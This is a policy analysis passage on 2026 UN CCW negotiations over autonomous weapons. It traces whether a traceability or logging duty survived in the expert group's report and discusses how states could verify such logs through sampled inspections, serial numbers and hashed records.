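In September 2026, In den Bosch put on record how the group understood its description of these weapons. According to a United Nations transcript, whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, not on what it was designed for. Choosing a particular enemy formation differs from choosing a class of targets and letting the system pick which objects in that class to attack. The farm-truck munition counts as autonomous because the commander chose only the class "rocket launchers". A logging duty based on this description would therefore cover it, even if its maker marketed it as an aid to the operator.

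### Did traceability return?

On 28 January 2026, In den Bosch discussed the December draft online with observers, who include campaigners, international organisations and states outside the treaty. Observers can argue for changes but cannot vote. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some of them objected to the loss of earlier language on predictability, reliability and traceability. Some also complained that the draft recommended testing, training and legal reviews rather than requiring them. In den Bosch asked participants to look for solutions instead of raising new ideas or objections.

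The word "traceability" would not by itself have created a duty to keep logs, as NATO's principles show. But states that wanted such a duty could have used the word as a basis for one.

The main dispute at the group's March meeting was over human control. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that the United States rejected the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations thought too weak to protect civilians. That week, In den Bosch issued revised versions of three of the draft's five sections, but not of Box V. Varella mentions no debate about traceability.

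The American wording has one advantage for preventing negligence. A rule that demanded only control would miss the failure of the farm-truck operator, who had control of the munition through a working link and an abort button but took no care. However, an operator who cannot stop a weapon has no chance to take care after launch, so a strong rule would need to require both control and care. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) likewise argues that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control, though it welcomes Box V's measures on interfaces, guidance and training.

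The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it the following week and said it covered control and human judgement, ways to reduce risk, and measures on responsibility and accountability. He did not mention traceability or logs. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had brought major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone, but it did not name the delegations or describe the paragraphs. Neither statement suggests that traceability returned, but both are too general to rule it out or to show which state, if any, blocked it.

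Even the agreed text has uncertain legal force. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new legal obligations and that "must" refers only to duties a state already has. If other states read it the same way, adding a logging duty to the report would not have bound any state. A binding duty would have to go into a later treaty.

### What the Review Conference decided

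The CCW's members hold a review conference every few years to decide what to do next. Before the November 2026 conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate from the rolling text, 66 of them CCW members. In a statement to the expert group, Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the text as it stood or a stronger version.

The Red Cross also supported the draft as a basis for a binding treaty, and in August it called for negotiations in 2027 (ICRC, 2026). It wanted to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly and a rule limiting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks. These rules would prohibit some of the most dangerous uses, including strikes on ordinary trucks that enemy soldiers might have taken over. They would not have saved the farmer, because the crew believed it was attacking a rocket launcher,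 which is military by nature.

The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the CCW's 128 members decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia blocked the mandate. The members instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and will decide only after that whether it should be binding.

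A group of seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the call for a binding protocol. Their supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. According to JURIST, the count in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* includes states that are only open to negotiating a treaty, so the majority in favor of one may be smaller than the title suggests.

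Russia argued that existing law already governs the technology. The United States favoured voluntary norms, and there is a reasonable case for them, at least on logging. What logs should record will change as weapons change, and a defence ministry can update a manual much faster than 128 states can amend a treaty. The United States had already suggested automatic logs as good practice in 2019, without waiting for other states to agree. A treaty that the main military powers refuse to join would also not cover many of the weapons.

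A state can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient. The Pentagon's cuts to its test office and civilian-harm staff show how quickly a government can shrink its own safeguards. A treaty could set the basic duty, such as recording every prompt and response, and leave the technical details to an annex that experts update. The CCW's mine protocol already has a technical annex that sets out what to record.

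Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Both reactions are understandable. The group will now draft an instrument instead of only discussing its elements, but the draft may end up as advice. A duty to keep logs would fit easily into the draft, beside the existing measures on interfaces and training.

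### What a verifiable logging duty would need

A treaty could simply say that states must keep logs. To let outsiders check that they do, it would need several more provisions.

A logging requirement would have to define which weapons it covers, the minimum entries in each log, and how long states must keep the logs. It would also have to cover broken recorders, or an army could blame every missing log on a fault. The weapon could be built to launch only if its recorder is working, except in urgent self-defence, which the commander would have to justify in writing.

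Inspectors would then need a way to detect missing logs. They could check a random sample of strikes. If a fraction f of the strikes lack a genuine log and the inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of strikes involve a violation, checking ten strikes gives a 40% chance of finding one, and checking 60 gives a 95% chance. Even a small inspection team could deter an army from routinely skipping logs, but it would be unlikely to find a single hidden strike among thousands.

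The calculation assumes that the inspectors have a complete list of strikes, so an army could distort the result by leaving out embarrassing ones. Serial numbers would make this harder. Suppose an army has received 1,000 munitions, 640 are still in storage and it can produce logs for 350. It would then have to explain what happened to the other ten. Some may have burned in a warehouse fire, but the inspectors would know how many to ask about.

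The logs also have to be genuine, so each weapon would have to store their hash codes outside the army's control soon after the strike, as in Gubrud and Altmann's design. Otherwise, the army could invent a plausible log later.

### Why states resist inspection

Some of this information is valuable to an enemy. Serial numbers reveal how many munitions an army has left, and even the timing of hash codes could show when it was attacking most heavily. A delay of some months would reduce the danger, but an army in a long war might not consider any delay long enough.

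States also want to protect their software. Türkiye stated for the record in September that nothing in the group's report should require anyone to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. Inspectors could enforce a logging duty without the source code by comparing a weapon's inputs with its outputs. But they would probably have to examine the recorder's own software to test whether it leaves anything out. Separating the recorder from the targeting software would let a state open the recorder to inspection while keeping the targeting software secret.

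Another reason is that accurate records can hurt the state that keeps them. Prosecutors and hostile broadcasters can use complete logs against a government that could have denied everything if it had destroyed them. If only some states accept inspection, they may look worse than the states that refuse. A rule that treats an unexplained missing log as evidence against the state would reduce the advantage of destroying or withholding logs, but it would apply only to states that accept it.

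Rival governments can share sensitive weapon data if both expect to gain. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other recordings of the data that their missiles transmitted during flight tests. Governments may be less willing to share recordings from combat, because those could be used to convict their soldiers.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand an inspection of another member's site at short notice, though the inspected state can hide unrelated secrets. No member made such a demand in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because each feared a demand in return or an inspection that found nothing. If a logging treaty also relied on governments to accuse each other, its inspections could go unused too. Routine random checks would not require an accusation, but states would have to let inspectors in even when nothing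 appeared to be wrong.
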